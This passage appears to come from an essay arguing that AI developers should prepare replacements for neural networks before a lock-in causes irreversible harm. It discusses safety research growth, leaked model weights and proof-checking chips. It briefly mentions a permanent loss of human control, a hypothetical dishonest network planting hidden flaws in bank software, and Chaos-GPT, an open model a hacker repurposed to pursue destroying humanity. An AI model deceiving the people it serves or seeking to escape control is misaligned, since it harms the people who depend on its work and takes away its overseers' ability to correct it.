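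The ratio can also change. OpenAI reports that its documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77 per cent from January to September 2026, the largest increase in any of its main research areas, and that it grew faster after the attack on Hugging Face in July. But most of the growth came after something had gone wrong, which is too late if the first accident is irreversible. The added work also went into making neural networks safer, like most of what developers did during the 2026 pauses.

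A developer could change the ratio in advance by committing a share of its AI researchers to replacement work. The share could be small if the total were enormous. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents did the equivalent of 3.1 working days for every day a person worked, so a tenth of their time would be about 0.3 days for each day of human research. This measure is crude because an agent's day is worth less than a person's on difficult problems, though that matters less when a proof checker can verify the work.

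### Harm that outlasts the lock-in

After human extinction or a permanent loss of control, nobody could switch away from deep learning, even if the lock-in had been only slow or expensive to leave and somebody would eventually have invented a replacement.

Some smaller harms would remain after a successful switch. An engineered virus would keep spreading after the AI used to design it had been retired. If a dishonest network had written part of a bank's software, a hidden flaw could remain there for years after the bank replaced the network. The replacement programme would therefore have to inspect what the old systems had made, as well as the systems themselves.

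But many of the harms of depending on neural networks are reversible. A lender can reconsider a loan that its network wrongly refused, and a company that overpaid for chips loses money once. If these were the only harms, a temporary lock-in would be like Britain's use of small coal wagons, which wasted money for decades but left no danger behind when it ended.

Unlike the wagons, a neural network is easy to copy. In 2023, Meta gave academic researchers access to a powerful language model, and its weights leaked within a week. Tegmark and Omohundro also describe how an anonymous hacker turned another open model into "Chaos-GPT", with the stated goal of destroying humanity. It couldn't do so, but a later system might. A company that replaces its own network doesn't delete the copies other people have.

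Responsible companies could therefore adopt replacements long before the dangerous period ends. The proof-checking chips that Tegmark and Omohundro propose would not run the leaked copies, but older chips would still run them until those chips wore out.
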